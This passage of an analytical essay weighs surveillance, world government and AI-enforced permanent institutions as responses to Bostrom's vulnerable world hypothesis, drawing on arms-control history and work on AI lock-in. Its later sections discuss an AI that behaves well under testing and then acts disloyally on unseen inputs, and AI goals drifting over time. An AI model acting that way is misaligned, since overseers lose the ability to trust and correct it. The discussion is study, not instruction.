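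The general name for this approach is structured transparency, which means designing a system so that each person learns only what they need to know and no single person can misuse the whole. Bostrom suggests requiring several independent bodies to give permission before the system can operate. Suppose there are five, and a would-be tyrant has an independent 20% chance of gaining control of each. If all five must agree, the tyrant has about a 0.03% chance of controlling them all. But if each body also has an independent 5% chance of being unable to respond in an emergency, there is a 23% chance that the system will fail to start. If any three can give permission, the chance of failure falls to about 0.1%, but the tyrant's chance of controlling enough bodies rises to nearly 6%. Neither design protects against a government that seizes all five at once.

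*Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (2020) acknowledges that these tools are "not complete solutions in and of themselves". They can restrict a system to questions its operators have approved, but the operators may still approve bad ones. A dog trained to smell explosives cannot find banned books, whereas an AI system that watches for pathogens could probably start watching for political meetings after a software update. The safest monitors are therefore those that physically cannot detect anything but their intended target, such as a sensor that responds only to radiation. Nielsen says that surveillance could not, "with current understanding", protect everyone without relying on a trusted authority, though he finds many of the ideas promising.

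Narrow monitors also have to be designed to detect specific dangers. They could enforce a ban on known pathogens or nuclear materials, but they might miss a weapon that nobody had thought of. The Panopticon's one real advantage is that it records everything, so its operators could begin searching for a new danger as soon as they learned about it.

### Are powerful states the greater danger?

Maxwell Tabarrok argues in *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* that a global surveillance state would probably increase the risk of catastrophe, even setting aside its other harms. He notes that many of the deadliest events in history were massacres and famines that states inflicted on their own people. None killed 15% of humanity, Bostrom's threshold for the devastation of civilisation, but Tabarrok thinks they came closer than anything else.

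His main argument is that such a state could prevent disasters only while it remained in power, so even loyal officials would have a reason to crush dissent. They would also have a reason to hold back harmless inventions, because new industries give money and influence to new groups, such as the merchants and industrialists of feudal Europe. Less loyal officials would want the same powers for their own ends. The state would also want powerful weapons, partly to stay ahead of rebels, so it might develop the technologies it was supposed to prevent.

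Tabarrok also argues that a state able to prevent a catastrophe might not do so. Governments have the power to end wasteful farm subsidies, yet most keep them because the subsidies benefit a small, well-organised group. A surveillance state might ignore a danger for similar reasons.

Bostrom analyses the Panopticon without recommending it overall, so some of this criticism is aimed at a proposal he did not make. He also raises the danger that rulers might destroy their own populations. In a footnote, he notes that mass killing usually harms a ruler today because it provokes revolts and ruins the economy, and that an AI police force and robot workers could remove both restraints. But he adds that the AI police would presumably let a ruler stay in power without killing a large share of the population, and that automation would make it cheap to give everybody a high standard of living. This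 makes it doubtful that a surveillance state with very advanced AI would have to execute huge numbers of dissenters, as Tabarrok predicts. His fear that the state would stop serving the public still applies, because rulers who have nothing to fear from their citizens have less reason to please them.

Another reply is that strong surveillance might be needed only for certain activities, and only until better defences arrive. Tabarrok answers that nobody has shown how to make a powerful state give up its powers afterwards. If the vulnerability were permanent, the surveillance could never end, and the risk of tyranny would accumulate. If a tyrant had a 0.1% chance of gaining control of the system each year, the chance over a thousand years would be 63%.

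A rough calculation shows when the protection might be worth that risk. Let p be the chance that an easy method of destroying civilisation exists and somebody would otherwise use it, s the share of such disasters that surveillance would prevent, and t the amount by which it raises the chance of permanent tyranny. If the two outcomes are equally bad, surveillance reduces the total danger only if

p × s > t.

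With p at 2% and s at 50%, the system is worthwhile only if it adds less than one percentage point to the chance of permanent tyranny. Governments have often abused much weaker systems, so few people could be confident that it would. *On the vulnerable world hypothesis* (Brewer, 2022) concludes that worldwide real-time surveillance is not a good idea "as things stand", and these numbers support that conclusion. But if somebody discovered an easy way to destroy civilisation and no defence was in sight, p would be close to 100%, and even a 40% chance of tyranny would be the smaller danger.

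The case for surveillance would therefore be strongest after the discovery, when it might be too late to build the system. Controls on rare materials and narrow monitors ease this dilemma because they add much less to the risk of tyranny, so they are worth having even when p is small. They would not help against a weapon that anyone could make from ordinary materials. Nobody has yet designed a system for that case that is both reliable enough to catch every plotter and safe to entrust to a government.

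## Whether safety needs a single world authority

A country that policed its own territory perfectly could still lose most of its people to a pathogen released abroad. For this reason, Bostrom argues that surviving some technologies would require effective global governance as well as preventive policing. The most complete form would be a singleton, but treaties or a balance of power might provide the same protection with less danger of tyranny.

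### What a singleton is

*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. This agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its existence and supremacy, and it effectively controls major features of its domain, such as taxation and the division of territory. A democratic world republic, a world dictatorship and a superintelligent machine could all qualify. So could a moral code that nearly everyone followed and enforced, because Bostrom counts people who act together on shared values as an agency.

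A singleton need not manage daily life. A superintelligent machine might enforce a few background rules, such as a ban on certain weapons, and otherwise go almost unnoticed.

A world state is usually a singleton, but not if independent space colonies are within reach of Earth or a province could successfully rebel. A hegemon, the strongest of several states, becomes a singleton only when no rival or coalition can threaten its supremacy. A narrow treaty regime has no supreme decision-maker. Its members agree to limit one activity, such as making nuclear weapons, but keep their own armies and taxes and usually the right to withdraw.

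### Why national policing might not be enough

Suppose a single release of an easily made pathogen could kill billions of people. Every state would have to stop everyone on its territory from making it, and Bostrom says it would be unacceptable for even one to fail. He compares a state that refused, perhaps because its constitution protects privacy, to a failed state that shelters pirates. Voluntary cooperation would have to be extremely reliable. If each of the 193 UN members had an independent 99% chance of keeping adequate controls, the chance that all of them did would be only 14%. Raising that to 99% would require each member's chance to be 99.995%.

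Policing citizens helps even less when a nuclear first strike is safe for the attacker, because the danger then comes from governments. When harm builds up gradually, as with extreme warming, each state gains by leaving costly emissions cuts to others. Bostrom concludes that a general ability to survive dangerous inventions requires a way to make states cooperate even when their vital interests are at stake.

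He also doubts that states could arrange this in time once a danger became obvious. Negotiations can take decades, and by the time one reluctant country agrees, another may have changed its mind. Although everyone accepted during the Cold War that the nuclear danger was real, governments spent well over $10 trillion on nuclear weapons and achieved only limited disarmament.

The argument for a single world authority is weaker for pathogens than for weapons that states want. Almost no government wants its citizens to be able to kill billions, so most would adopt controls if they could afford them, and rich countries could pay for those that couldn't. Compulsion would be needed only where a government refused or had lost control of its territory. But when a weapon gives its owner an advantage over other states, even governments that fear it have reason to build it.

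### How much the authority would have to control

Bostrom's argument supports an authority that can prevent wars between great powers, stop arms races in weapons of mass destruction, and regulate the most dangerous technologies. The authority would not need to make states cooperate on anything else. A body that could only inspect laboratories and destroy forbidden weapons would not be a singleton by his definition, because it would not control taxes or borders.

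However, a body with narrow legal authority might still need overwhelming force. To take a weapon from a great power that refused to give it up, the body would have to be able to defeat that power or persuade other states to do so. Bostrom suggests, for instance, that a global institution might keep its own nuclear arsenal in case a state broke a ban. Only its rules and the loyalty of its staff would stop it from using those weapons to take control of everything else. If it relied on its members' armies instead, it would be safer for the members but probably powerless against the strongest of them.

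A world authority would need much less force if the dangerous technology depended on a rare ingredient. A body that controlled the world's uranium could refuse to supply a country and would rarely have to invade one. This idea was behind the first serious attempt to control a weapon globally.

### The Baruch Plan and later treaties

In early 1946, consultants to the American government, led by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, designed a single-purpose authority for nuclear technology. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) describes the consultants' proposal, the Acheson–Lilienthal Plan. A United Nations agency would own the world's uranium mines and run every nuclear plant with a military use, while countries could still operate civilian power stations. The agency would spread its plants across many countries so that no country could seize them all if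 the agency collapsed. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, the plan relied more on openness and cooperation than on immediate punishment.

Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the American proposal to the United Nations that June, made it harsher. He wanted swift and certain punishment for violators, possibly including atomic attack, with no country able to veto the punishment. The Soviet Union would have to permit a survey of its nuclear resources at the start, while the United States would give up little until later. Henry Wallace, the American secretary of commerce, objected that the Soviet Union had only two things to bargain with, American ignorance of its research and of its uranium supplies, and that Baruch was asking it to give up both immediately.

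The Soviet counterproposal put disarmament first. Countries would destroy all their atomic bombs within three months, punish violators under their own laws, and keep the veto. In the final vote in December 1946, ten countries supported Baruch's plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto.

Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that better diplomacy would have saved the plan. They find it hard to imagine inspections that would have satisfied the United States without seeming to threaten the Soviet Union's survival. Neither government was strongly committed, either. Many American officials expected to keep their monopoly for years. In 1948, a year before the first Soviet bomb test, General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, wrote that Soviet industry used axle grease where American industry used fine lubricating oils. Soviet documents in the University of Maryland Digital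 Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* show that Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, followed the talks carefully but did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or desirable.

The argument over the veto distracted both sides from a deeper problem, which was that the only real punishment for a great power was war, and the plan was meant to avoid such a war. Wallace pointed out that if a country broke the treaty, the others could respond however they liked, even by declaring war, regardless of the voting rules.

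Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) recounts how governments later settled for the much weaker International Atomic Energy Agency, created in 1957, and suggests that partial, targeted enforcement may be far more feasible than a single powerful monopoly on a dangerous technology. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, supports this view. It has 191 parties, only nine states have nuclear weapons, and as far as anyone knows no terrorist group has ever had one.

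The Non-Proliferation Treaty is under strain. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) reports that the treaty's members failed to agree on a final document in May 2026, for the third conference in a row. According to Arms Control Today's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026), the United States insisted on a passage faulting Iran. Iran rejected it and objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites. The failure is a sign of mistrust, but the treaty's obligations remain in force.

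Nine nuclear-armed states may be few enough for deterrence to keep the peace among them. But if one person in any state without adequate controls could make a pathogen that ended civilisation, nine such states would be far too many. A treaty that limited the exceptions to nine states could therefore count as a success for nuclear weapons but would be a fatal failure for such pathogens.

Countries did better with the Montreal Protocol of 1987, under which they phased out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), industrial gases that damage the ozone layer. Members restricted trade in CFCs with non-members and helped poorer countries pay for substitutes, which gave governments good reasons to join. The protocol also survived cheating. In 2018, scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years. They later traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then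 fell again. The ozone layer could withstand a few years of violations, but a single violation involving an extinction-level pathogen might be fatal.

Bostrom contrasts the success of the Montreal Protocol with the world's slow progress on global warming. Fossil fuels are much harder to replace than CFCs were, so each country has more to gain by leaving the effort to others. The protocol shows that countries can solve a Type-2b problem, in which many small harms add up, without a singleton. But it gives less reason to expect success when the harmful activity is very profitable.

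### Inspections and threats without a central authority

AI might ease the conflict between openness and security that helped defeat the Baruch Plan. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) suggests that AI systems could inspect a rival's data centre and report only whether it was following the rules, whereas human inspectors might later reveal secrets they had seen. But both governments would have to trust the inspecting system, and a clean report on one site would not show whether a government had hidden another. To find hidden sites, inspectors would need the kind of broad access that frightened Soviet leaders in 1946.

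Countries can also watch one another without creating a central body. Hendrycks and colleagues use the Open Skies Treaty as their model, which let members fly unarmed aircraft over each other's territory to look for military preparations. This kind of monitoring works best on large installations, and it lasts only while governments want it to. The United States left the treaty in 2020 and Russia in 2021.

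Their main proposal relies on threats. They expect that if one state tried to dominate the world with superintelligent AI, its rivals would sabotage the project before it was finished. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with mutual assured destruction. Rivals would start with spying and hidden sabotage, and could escalate to open cyberattacks or even missile strikes on data centres. Protecting the data centres by burying them would be difficult, since construction could take three to five times as long and rivals could interfere during the work.

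Unlike ordinary deterrence, sabotage can stop people who don't fear punishment. It might therefore work against any future danger that requires a huge, visible machine, such as the known designs for triggering vacuum decay. But Barnett and Scher point out that each project's security would have to be strong enough to keep out terrorists, yet weak enough for rival states to see its progress and disrupt it. They rate the risk of war under such an arrangement as high. The arrangement also depends on projects being visible, and a future invention that needed only a small laboratory would not be.

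### Limits on power in space

Across interstellar distances, inspectors and saboteurs would both be slow to arrive. In *Introduction to the Vulnerable Universe Hypothesis*, Stone considers capping the resources any civilisation may own below the level needed to start a galaxy-wide disaster. A single enforcer would be allowed more than the cap so that it could stop anyone who broke the rule. But several civilisations might pool their resources, so the enforcer would also have to monitor their communications. It could also become corrupt or cause the disaster itself. An enforcer that nobody else could resist would be very close to a singleton.

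Alternatively, neighbouring civilisations could enforce the cap by jointly containing any that exceeded it. This would avoid relying on a single enforcer that could become corrupt, but Stone expects that among billions of civilisations, a few would often decide that the limit was foolish and combine their resources.

An energy cap also works only if causing the disaster takes a lot of energy. Stone thinks vacuum decay might take at least the energy of a star, but Strumia's multi-beam machine would be enormous without using much energy. If such a machine could work, an energy cap wouldn't stop it, though a limit on very large structures might still help.

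Stone also suggests building monitoring into the infrastructure that every civilisation uses. The monitors would delete irrelevant data and raise an alarm if anyone began building a dangerous device. They would have no weapons, so somebody else would have to respond. Even if help came from a star only 4.2 light years away, the alarm and the response together would take at least 8.4 years. Unless the device took longer than that to build, the monitors would need an armed force nearby, and that force could be dangerous too.

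Finally, people could limit space settlement by staying in the Solar System or sending out only machines that can't act independently. Stone rejects staying in the Solar System because it would give up most of the future's potential value.

Each arrangement has a weakness that corresponds to one or more of Bostrom's types of vulnerability.

| Arrangement | Reach | Speed | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|---|
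| Single-purpose enforcement body | One technology, in every state weak enough to compel | Fast if it has its own forces | A weapon that a great power will not give up (Type-2a) |
| Treaty with AI inspectors | Declared sites in member states | Fast detection, slow punishment | Secret work by a small group (Type-1) |
| Mutual monitoring | Large, visible projects | Fast detection, uncertain response | An attack that someone can prepare in a kitchen (Type-1) |
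| Mutual deterrence | Governments with something to lose | Immediate | A safe first strike (Type-2a), or attackers who accept death (Type-1) |
| Resource caps in space | Disasters that need vast resources | Years or centuries between stars | A cheap disaster, such as self-copying machines (Type-1) |
| Built-in monitoring in space | Everyone who uses the infrastructure | Instant alarm, but help may be years away | A danger that nobody has recognised (Type-0) |
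| Limits on settlement | The number of independent actors | No response needed | A disaster that one remaining settlement can cause (Type-0 or Type-1) |

Combining arrangements would cover more of these cases. For example, great powers could deter one another from war while jointly funding biological controls in every country. The hardest case for any combination is a technology that is easy to hide and useful to governments, because states would have a motive to cheat and little fear of being caught.

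A singleton would not remove every danger either. Good coordination does not prevent Type-0 accidents, and a world authority might also approve an experiment that turns out to be catastrophic. With no rivals to race against, it could wait for more evidence, but nobody outside it could overrule its mistakes.

### The costs of having only one authority

Bostrom worries mainly that if a singleton goes bad, a whole civilisation goes bad with it. When one country adopts a ruinous policy today, its people can emigrate, its rivals can overtake it, and reformers can point to places that are better run. Under a bad singleton there would be nowhere else to go and no outside model to copy. A world government captured by an extreme ideology or a special interest group might never allow the experiments that could reveal a better way to live. A world government would also be further from its citizens than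 national governments, which could make it less responsive and, in some people's eyes, less legitimate.

A good singleton could reduce these dangers by preserving a variety of societies within it. Bostrom also warns against assuming that every singleton would share the faults of large human bureaucracies, such as rigidity and a tendency to expand their own powers. A superintelligent machine might have neither fault. But unlike the variety among independent countries, the variety within a singleton would last only as long as the authority tolerated it.

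Dividing power protects against universal tyranny but gives more actors the chance to destroy everyone. Suppose each independent government has a 10% chance of falling under malevolent rule in a given century. With one world government, the chance that everyone lives under such rule is 10%. With ten independent governments, that chance falls to one in ten billion, but the chance that at least one government is malevolent rises to 65%. Ten governments are much safer if malevolent rulers can only oppress their own people, but a single government is safer if any malevolent ruler could and would destroy the world. The case for a single world government therefore depends on how destructive future weapons are and on whether malevolent rulers would want to use them, given that most tyrants want to go on ruling.

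### How a single authority might arise

Bostrom observes that if the only goal is to survive dangerous technologies, the authority need not be democratic or even fully legitimate. In theory, one superpower would be enough if it became so dominant that it could impose protective measures on everyone else in an emergency. This could also be faster than negotiating a treaty. He treats such dominance as a weak or latent form of global governance, and he does not say that it would be desirable overall.

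An advantage in weapons is not necessarily enough to enforce controls on other states. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs for four years after 1945, but it could not make the Soviet Union accept inspections. It had fewer than 20 bombs in 1947. A hegemon would also presumably keep the weapons it denied to others, so the world's safety would depend on its restraint and its ability to avoid accidents.

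A state's attempt to become dominant could itself start a war. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that rivals would not passively let one state build a superintelligence that could control them. They note that Bertrand Russell proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s.

Barnett and Scher list seven challenges for an American project to control the world's AI development, including keeping its lead, avoiding war, keeping control of its own AI, and preventing its leaders from seizing power. If the project had an independent 90% chance of meeting each one, its chance of meeting all seven would be 48%. They partly agree with Bostrom, in that they think such a project would leave little risk of misuse by terrorists, but they rate the risks of war and permanent tyranny as high.

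These objections are mostly about the race to build advanced AI. If one state or company had already finished that race far ahead, its rivals might be unable to resist. That would lower the danger of war but raise the danger of tyranny, because nobody could force the winner to share power.

A singleton could also form slowly and by consent. Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that life from Earth will eventually form one, partly because human societies have grown from small bands into states and international organisations. He notes that the League of Nations and the United Nations both followed world wars, so a future catastrophe might create support for something stronger. The Acheson–Lilienthal Plan shows that governments can take radical proposals seriously after a shock, although their interest in it lasted less than a year.

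Waiting for consent adds risk, but that risk may be small compared with the danger of using force. Suppose an attempt to take control of the world had a 20% chance of starting a war that ended civilisation, and would otherwise remove all further risk. The attempt would be as dangerous as living for 22 centuries with a risk of 1% per century, or for about two centuries with a risk of 10% per century. At 1% per century, a hundred years of negotiation would add only one percentage point to the chance of catastrophe.

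## How long a world authority built for security could last

An authority that guards against a permanent vulnerability can never stop, and even short interruptions would be dangerous. Suppose an easily made weapon creates a 10% yearly rate of catastrophe whenever nobody is preventing its use. If the authority collapses once every thousand years and people take five years to rebuild it, each gap carries a 39% chance of catastrophe. The chance of getting through ten such gaps without a catastrophe is less than 1%.

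To have a 99% chance of lasting a million years without a gap, an authority would have to keep its risk of failing below about one in 100 million per year. Past states had a far higher risk. Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues (2023), in *The vulnerability of aging states*, found that a premodern state's risk of ending rose over its first 200 years and then levelled off, and some states lasted for millennia.

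*AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, argues that if artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, it could keep an institution pursuing a chosen goal for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. That goal could be enforcing a ban on certain weapons of mass destruction. AGI here means AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human, and lock-in means that some values or institutions persist for a very long time because nothing can dislodge them. Most of the world's economic and military powers would have to agree to create and arm the institution, and the paper does not predict that they will.

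The institution would need to preserve a detailed statement of its goal, use AI systems that faithfully pursued that goal, and withstand disruption from inside and outside.

### Preserving the rules

A written law leaves some questions unanswered because its writers never considered them, and later generations may be unable to ask. Nobody can ask the writers of the Bible about a new technology, for example. Finnveden and colleagues therefore suggest storing a mind along with the text. This could be an AI system that had discussed many difficult cases with the founders, or a digital emulation of a founder's brain if that becomes possible. Either would be stored as digital data, which computers can preserve almost perfectly.

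Suppose each copy of a digit has a 1% chance of flipping from 0 to 1, or back, in a given year. Once a year, a computer compares all the copies and corrects them to match the majority. With three copies, an error survives only if at least two flip in the same year. The chance of this is

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003.

More copies make it fall very quickly.

| Copies | Chance that the majority is wrong after one year | Chance of at least one such error in a million years |
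|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | practically certain |
| 3 | 3 in 10,000 | practically certain |
| 5 | 1 in 100,000 | practically certain |
| 11 | 1 in 2.3 billion | 0.04% |
| 21 | 3 in 10^17 | 1 in 31 billion |

With 31 copies, even a billion-digit record would have only about a 0.3% chance of an error in a trillion years. Real storage is much more reliable than this, and better codes give the same protection with less duplication.

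The example depends on the copies failing independently. A meteorite that hit a computer would destroy every digit on it at once, so the copies have to be far apart. They also must not share a hidden weakness. If every site used the same repair program, and that program had a one-in-a-million chance each year of corrupting every copy, the chance of losing the record within a million years would be 63%, however many copies there were.

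### Carrying them out and surviving

Nobody yet knows how to guarantee that an AI system has the goals its developers intend. Finnveden and colleagues think a lasting institution would need to solve only an easier version of this problem. Its AI systems would not have to be much more capable than humans. A dominant institution could also ban rival AI, so it could use slow and expensive tests. And an AI system that enforced a weapons ban would not have to judge every borderline case as the institution's founders would, as long as it stopped all flagrant violations and rarely interfered with anything else.

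The institution could rebuild after any local disaster from copies of the AI systems and their equipment scattered around the Earth. Against rebels, it could rely on loyal AI systems that far outnumbered people. In the extreme case, one AI system with human-level abilities would watch each person. In 2022, it cost about $10 an hour, or $88,000 a year, to rent computing power that may match a human brain's. That is roughly 600 times the $140 a year that Bostrom hoped surveillance might cost. Computing prices have fallen by a factor of between 6 and 300 per decade, and at those rates the gap would close in 11 to 36 years.

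Finnveden and his co-authors describe the arguments about preserving goals and preventing disruption as solid, and the argument about faithful AI as somewhat less certain. They know of no credible objection to total stability, but they can't rule out every source of drift. They are most confident that a civilisation could remain stable for millions of years on Earth, because it could do so by stagnating completely. Leaving aside encounters with aliens, they think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years, and they say the arguments fairly robustly support a probability of at least 20%.

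These estimates concern whether the institution would survive, but it could survive and still fail to prevent a catastrophe. An institution that defeats a coup can learn from the mistakes that allowed it, but nobody can learn from a pathogen that kills everyone. Finnveden and his co-authors point out that pandemics would not threaten an institution made of AI systems. The institution could therefore outlive all the people it was supposed to protect. They accept that preventing worldwide destruction might take extensive surveillance, and reply that any civilisation wanting to avoid imminent destruction would have to accept it. This is a reasonable argument for accepting surveillance, but it does not show that the surveillance would catch every plotter for a million years.

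### What ended earlier regimes

Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years before foreign armies destroyed it. Outsiders can also undermine a regime without invading. The economist Bryan Caplan argues that members of the Soviet Communist Party lost faith in their system partly because people elsewhere were obviously richer and happier. AI alone would not remove the threat from foreign rivals, but a world authority would have no such rivals, at least until it encountered an alien civilisation.

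Karnofsky suggested that advanced AI could lead to societies that stay stable for billions of years, and Robin Hanson objected on his blog that competition would keep the world changing. In *Weak point in “most important century”* (2021), Karnofsky calls competition between societies the source of instability that technology seems least likely to eliminate. He concedes that his original discussion was "pretty hand-wavy" and that he is far from confident, but he gives three ways military competition might end. Whoever first automates research could gain the equivalent of several centuries' lead, the great powers could divide up the galaxy by treaty, or space settlements could prove easier to defend than to attack.

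He adds that unending competition might also have a predictable result, a galaxy full of beings that do little except strive for resources. Hanson's critique similarly describes a future population that works almost all the time. Someone who fears an offence-dominant weapon would consider such a future dangerous even if it were predictable, because nobody would be enforcing a ban on it.

According to Finnveden and colleagues, an analysis by Anders Sandberg indicates that eliminating ageing would keep the average dictator in power only about four years longer. However, Caplan considers succession by far the biggest cause of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. Both can be true, because most dictators lose power before they grow old, while a regime that outlives its founder must trust somebody new. AI systems don't age, and an institution could keep copies of them indefinitely.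 In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill imagines Stalin uploading his mind and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself.

Hanson argues in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022) that immortality does not produce stable values, because cities, firms and nations can last indefinitely, yet their values often change greatly. This is a good objection to relying on long life alone, but an AI institution, unlike a city, could restore its members from backups if their values changed.

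New technologies and ideas have also transformed governments. Agriculture probably made people more accepting of hierarchy, and printing helped Protestantism spread. At technological maturity there would be no more inventions to cause such changes. Until then, a dominant institution could probably adopt each invention before any weak rival could use it to take over. New ideas could still arise after the last invention, but they would threaten the institution only if they could change the behaviour of the systems that ran it.

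Most successful coups depend on soldiers or police who join in or stand aside. If loyal machines replaced them, coups could no longer succeed this way, and an unarmed population would have little chance of winning a revolt. Finnveden and his co-authors are most uncertain about computer security. In a centralised world, a single hack might do worldwide damage that it could not do in a divided one.

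AI could therefore remove or weaken most of the known causes, but a deeper one may remain. In Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse*, which describes Scheffer's study of 324 states, the archaeologist Tim Kohler says that such events are often just triggers, whose effect depends on a society's internal dynamics. An institution protected against every familiar trigger might still become fragile and collapse after an unfamiliar one.

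### Changing meanings and drifting minds

Hanson calls this kind of decline rot. In *Will World Government Rot?*, he observes that programmers keep adding features to software and adapting it to new machines until its parts depend on one another so much that every change is hard to make. Eventually they discard it and start again. Legal systems also grow more tangled, although reformers such as the Roman emperor Justinian have sometimes simplified them. A world authority could not safely shut down while someone rewrote it. Hanson asks whether keeping such a system simple and modular would be enough. An authority with a single task would be easier to keep that way than one that governed everything.

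New technology can make a simple rule ambiguous, even if the rule is copied perfectly. For example, a ban on weapons that could kill a billion people might not settle whether a factory that could make almost anything is allowed, or whether a computer virus counts as a weapon once most of the population are digital minds it could kill. Finnveden and colleagues propose restarting the original AI interpreter whenever such a question arises. MacAskill compares this to conjuring the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the American constitution.

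But Madison would need to learn more than two centuries of history before he could rule on a data centre, and somebody would have to decide what to tell him. Finnveden and his co-authors would brief many copies of the interpreter in different ways and compare their answers. This removes errors that depend on the order in which a copy hears the arguments, but not errors in the information given to every copy. If the available evidence has a 1% chance of misleading every copy in the same way, a unanimous vote of a million copies still has a 1% chance of being wrong.

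The AI systems that do the daily work pose a different problem, because they have to learn. In humans, values seem to be mixed up with habits, intuitions and beliefs, so learning about the world can change what a person wants. If AI systems are similar, years of experience might gradually alter their goals. The institution could reset them often to a tested state, and use less experienced copies to supervise those that needed a long memory. (Finnveden and his co-authors acknowledge that this could be a moral catastrophe if the systems have interests of their own.)

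Testing can also miss a disloyal system, which could behave well until it saw something its testers could not produce, such as the solution to a mathematical problem they could not solve. Supervisors could watch the system more closely when such an input first appeared, or examine its internal computations for signs of disloyalty, though it is uncertain whether people will ever understand those computations well enough.

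If each branch of the guard kept its own version of the goal, small differences in interpretation could also eventually lead branches to fight over what it required. Brain emulations might be especially likely to fight, since each copy could care about its own happiness. A central interpreter could settle disputes, but its errors would spread to every branch. Finnveden and his co-authors suggest using several interpreters who resolve their disagreements before issuing a ruling.

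If an argument still divided the copies, a very cautious institution could refuse to consider it, stop philosophical inquiry, or halt technological progress. These options are why Finnveden and his co-authors are so confident that such an institution could last for millions of years on Earth. However, Bostrom regards permanent technological stagnation as an existential catastrophe, so the most reliable version of the institution might cause the kind of loss it was meant to prevent.

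### Distance and unknown physics

The Milky Way is about 100,000 light years across, so a branch at one edge would wait about 200,000 years for a ruling from a central authority at the other. Finnveden and colleagues note that a civilisation could avoid such delays by settling only a few nearby systems, where messages take several years. If it spread further, each expedition could carry identical values and a fixed procedure for settling differences with the others.

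This might preserve a religion or a constitution, but security also requires new information. Suppose the central authority discovers that its guards overlook some method of attack. The correction takes 10,000 years to reach a system 10,000 light years away, and someone there might discover the same method first. A local guard could protect itself by learning quickly and changing its own rules, but nobody could check those changes for drift until thousands of years later. If an attack could threaten the whole galaxy, one local mistake would be enough to cause a catastrophe, and each additional settled system would add a guard that could make one.

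Even an authority that never drifted from its original goals could fail because of physics it hadn't discovered. Finnveden and his colleagues note that people have studied the universe scientifically for only a few hundred years, so they can't be very sure what will happen over the next trillion. An authority could not easily know that it had reached technological maturity, or that its list of forbidden experiments was complete. If the list omitted a way to trigger vacuum decay, even perfect error correction would not add it, because error correction only keeps the list as it was first written.

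### The same recipe for tyranny

In extracts from his essay "The Totalitarian Threat", published on Econlib (2005), Caplan asks whether the short lives of the major totalitarian regimes were inherent or accidental. He thinks such regimes must choose loyal successors to last, but that while freer countries exist, a regime that wants to keep up with them must expose its future leaders to demoralising outside influences. He concludes that the great technological danger is anything that helps solve the succession problem, and that the great political danger is movement towards world government.

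A permanent guard like the one Finnveden and his co-authors describe would supply both. The features that would let it enforce a weapons ban for a million years would serve a tyrant equally well. In a later post on Econlib (2008), Caplan gave a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge within a thousand years and then last at least another thousand. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* puts the chance of stable totalitarianism at less than 1%, based on what it calls a highly simplified calculation. Both are rough guesses about the world in general, and the chance would presumably be higher if people deliberately built an ageless authority with no rivals.

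A tyrant could end up ruling for a million years without planning that far ahead at the start. MacAskill describes leaders who secure their power for ten years, use that time to secure the next 20, then the next 40, and so on. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". After 17 periods they would have ruled for 1.3 million years. If they had a 10% chance of losing power in each period, their chance of lasting that long would be 17%. If that risk started at 10% and halved each period, they would have an 81% chance of never losing power. A well-meaning authority could become permanent in the same gradual way, even if its founders intended it to be temporary.

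MacAskill also thinks rulers might be able to choose the preferences of future generations, most of whom he expects to be AI. Such a population would never rebel, so the rulers would not need to watch it. The same method could eliminate the apocalyptic residual, making everyone safer from deliberate attacks. But people designed to accept the ban might also accept everything else their rulers did, leaving nobody to point out mistakes.

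### Rigid rules or rules that can change

An authority that can correct its mistakes may also one day vote to abandon its security measures. Suppose it reviews its rules once a century, and each review has a 0.1% chance of wrongly abandoning those measures. Over 100,000 years, the chance that this happens is 63%. Rules that could never change would avoid this risk, but they might also make the founders' mistakes permanent. If there was a 20% chance that the founders made a grave error, there would be a 20% chance of living with that error permanently.

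Human history gives some reason to prefer flexibility. The University of Exeter quotes a comment on Scheffer's study that some societies survived crises and lasted much longer, but "had to reinvent themselves in the process". Francis Fukuyama argues in *America in Decay* that the stability of institutions leads to their decay. People create institutions to suit their circumstances, and when those circumstances change, habit and the interests of insiders prevent reform. AI systems might lack this self-interest, but a rigid goal would also leave them unable to adapt.

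Slow amendment could reduce the tension. Suppose reviews are held once a century, each independent of the others, and a change takes effect only after three in a row approve it. A proposal to drop the guard that has a 0.1% chance of approval at each review would take about 100 billion years to pass, on average. A proposal to correct a real error that has a 50% chance at each review would take an average of 14 reviews, or 1,400 years. That would be a terrible wait for people living under a bad law, but much shorter than keeping the law for a million years.

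The assumption of independence between generations is weak, because an argument that convinces one generation may well convince the next two. The case for relaxing security would also grow more persuasive the longer it prevented attacks, because people who had never seen an attack might doubt that anyone would attempt one.

### Fixing only the ban on catastrophe

An authority might instead make a few prohibitions permanent and leave everything else open. Finnveden and colleagues think it could be good for an institution to resist all change except from approved sources, such as democratic voting or moral reflection. They also think an institution nobody could overthrow might still let people change the system by voting. In a minimal version, machines would enforce a ban on a short list of weapons, and societies would remain free to choose their own laws, religions and economies.

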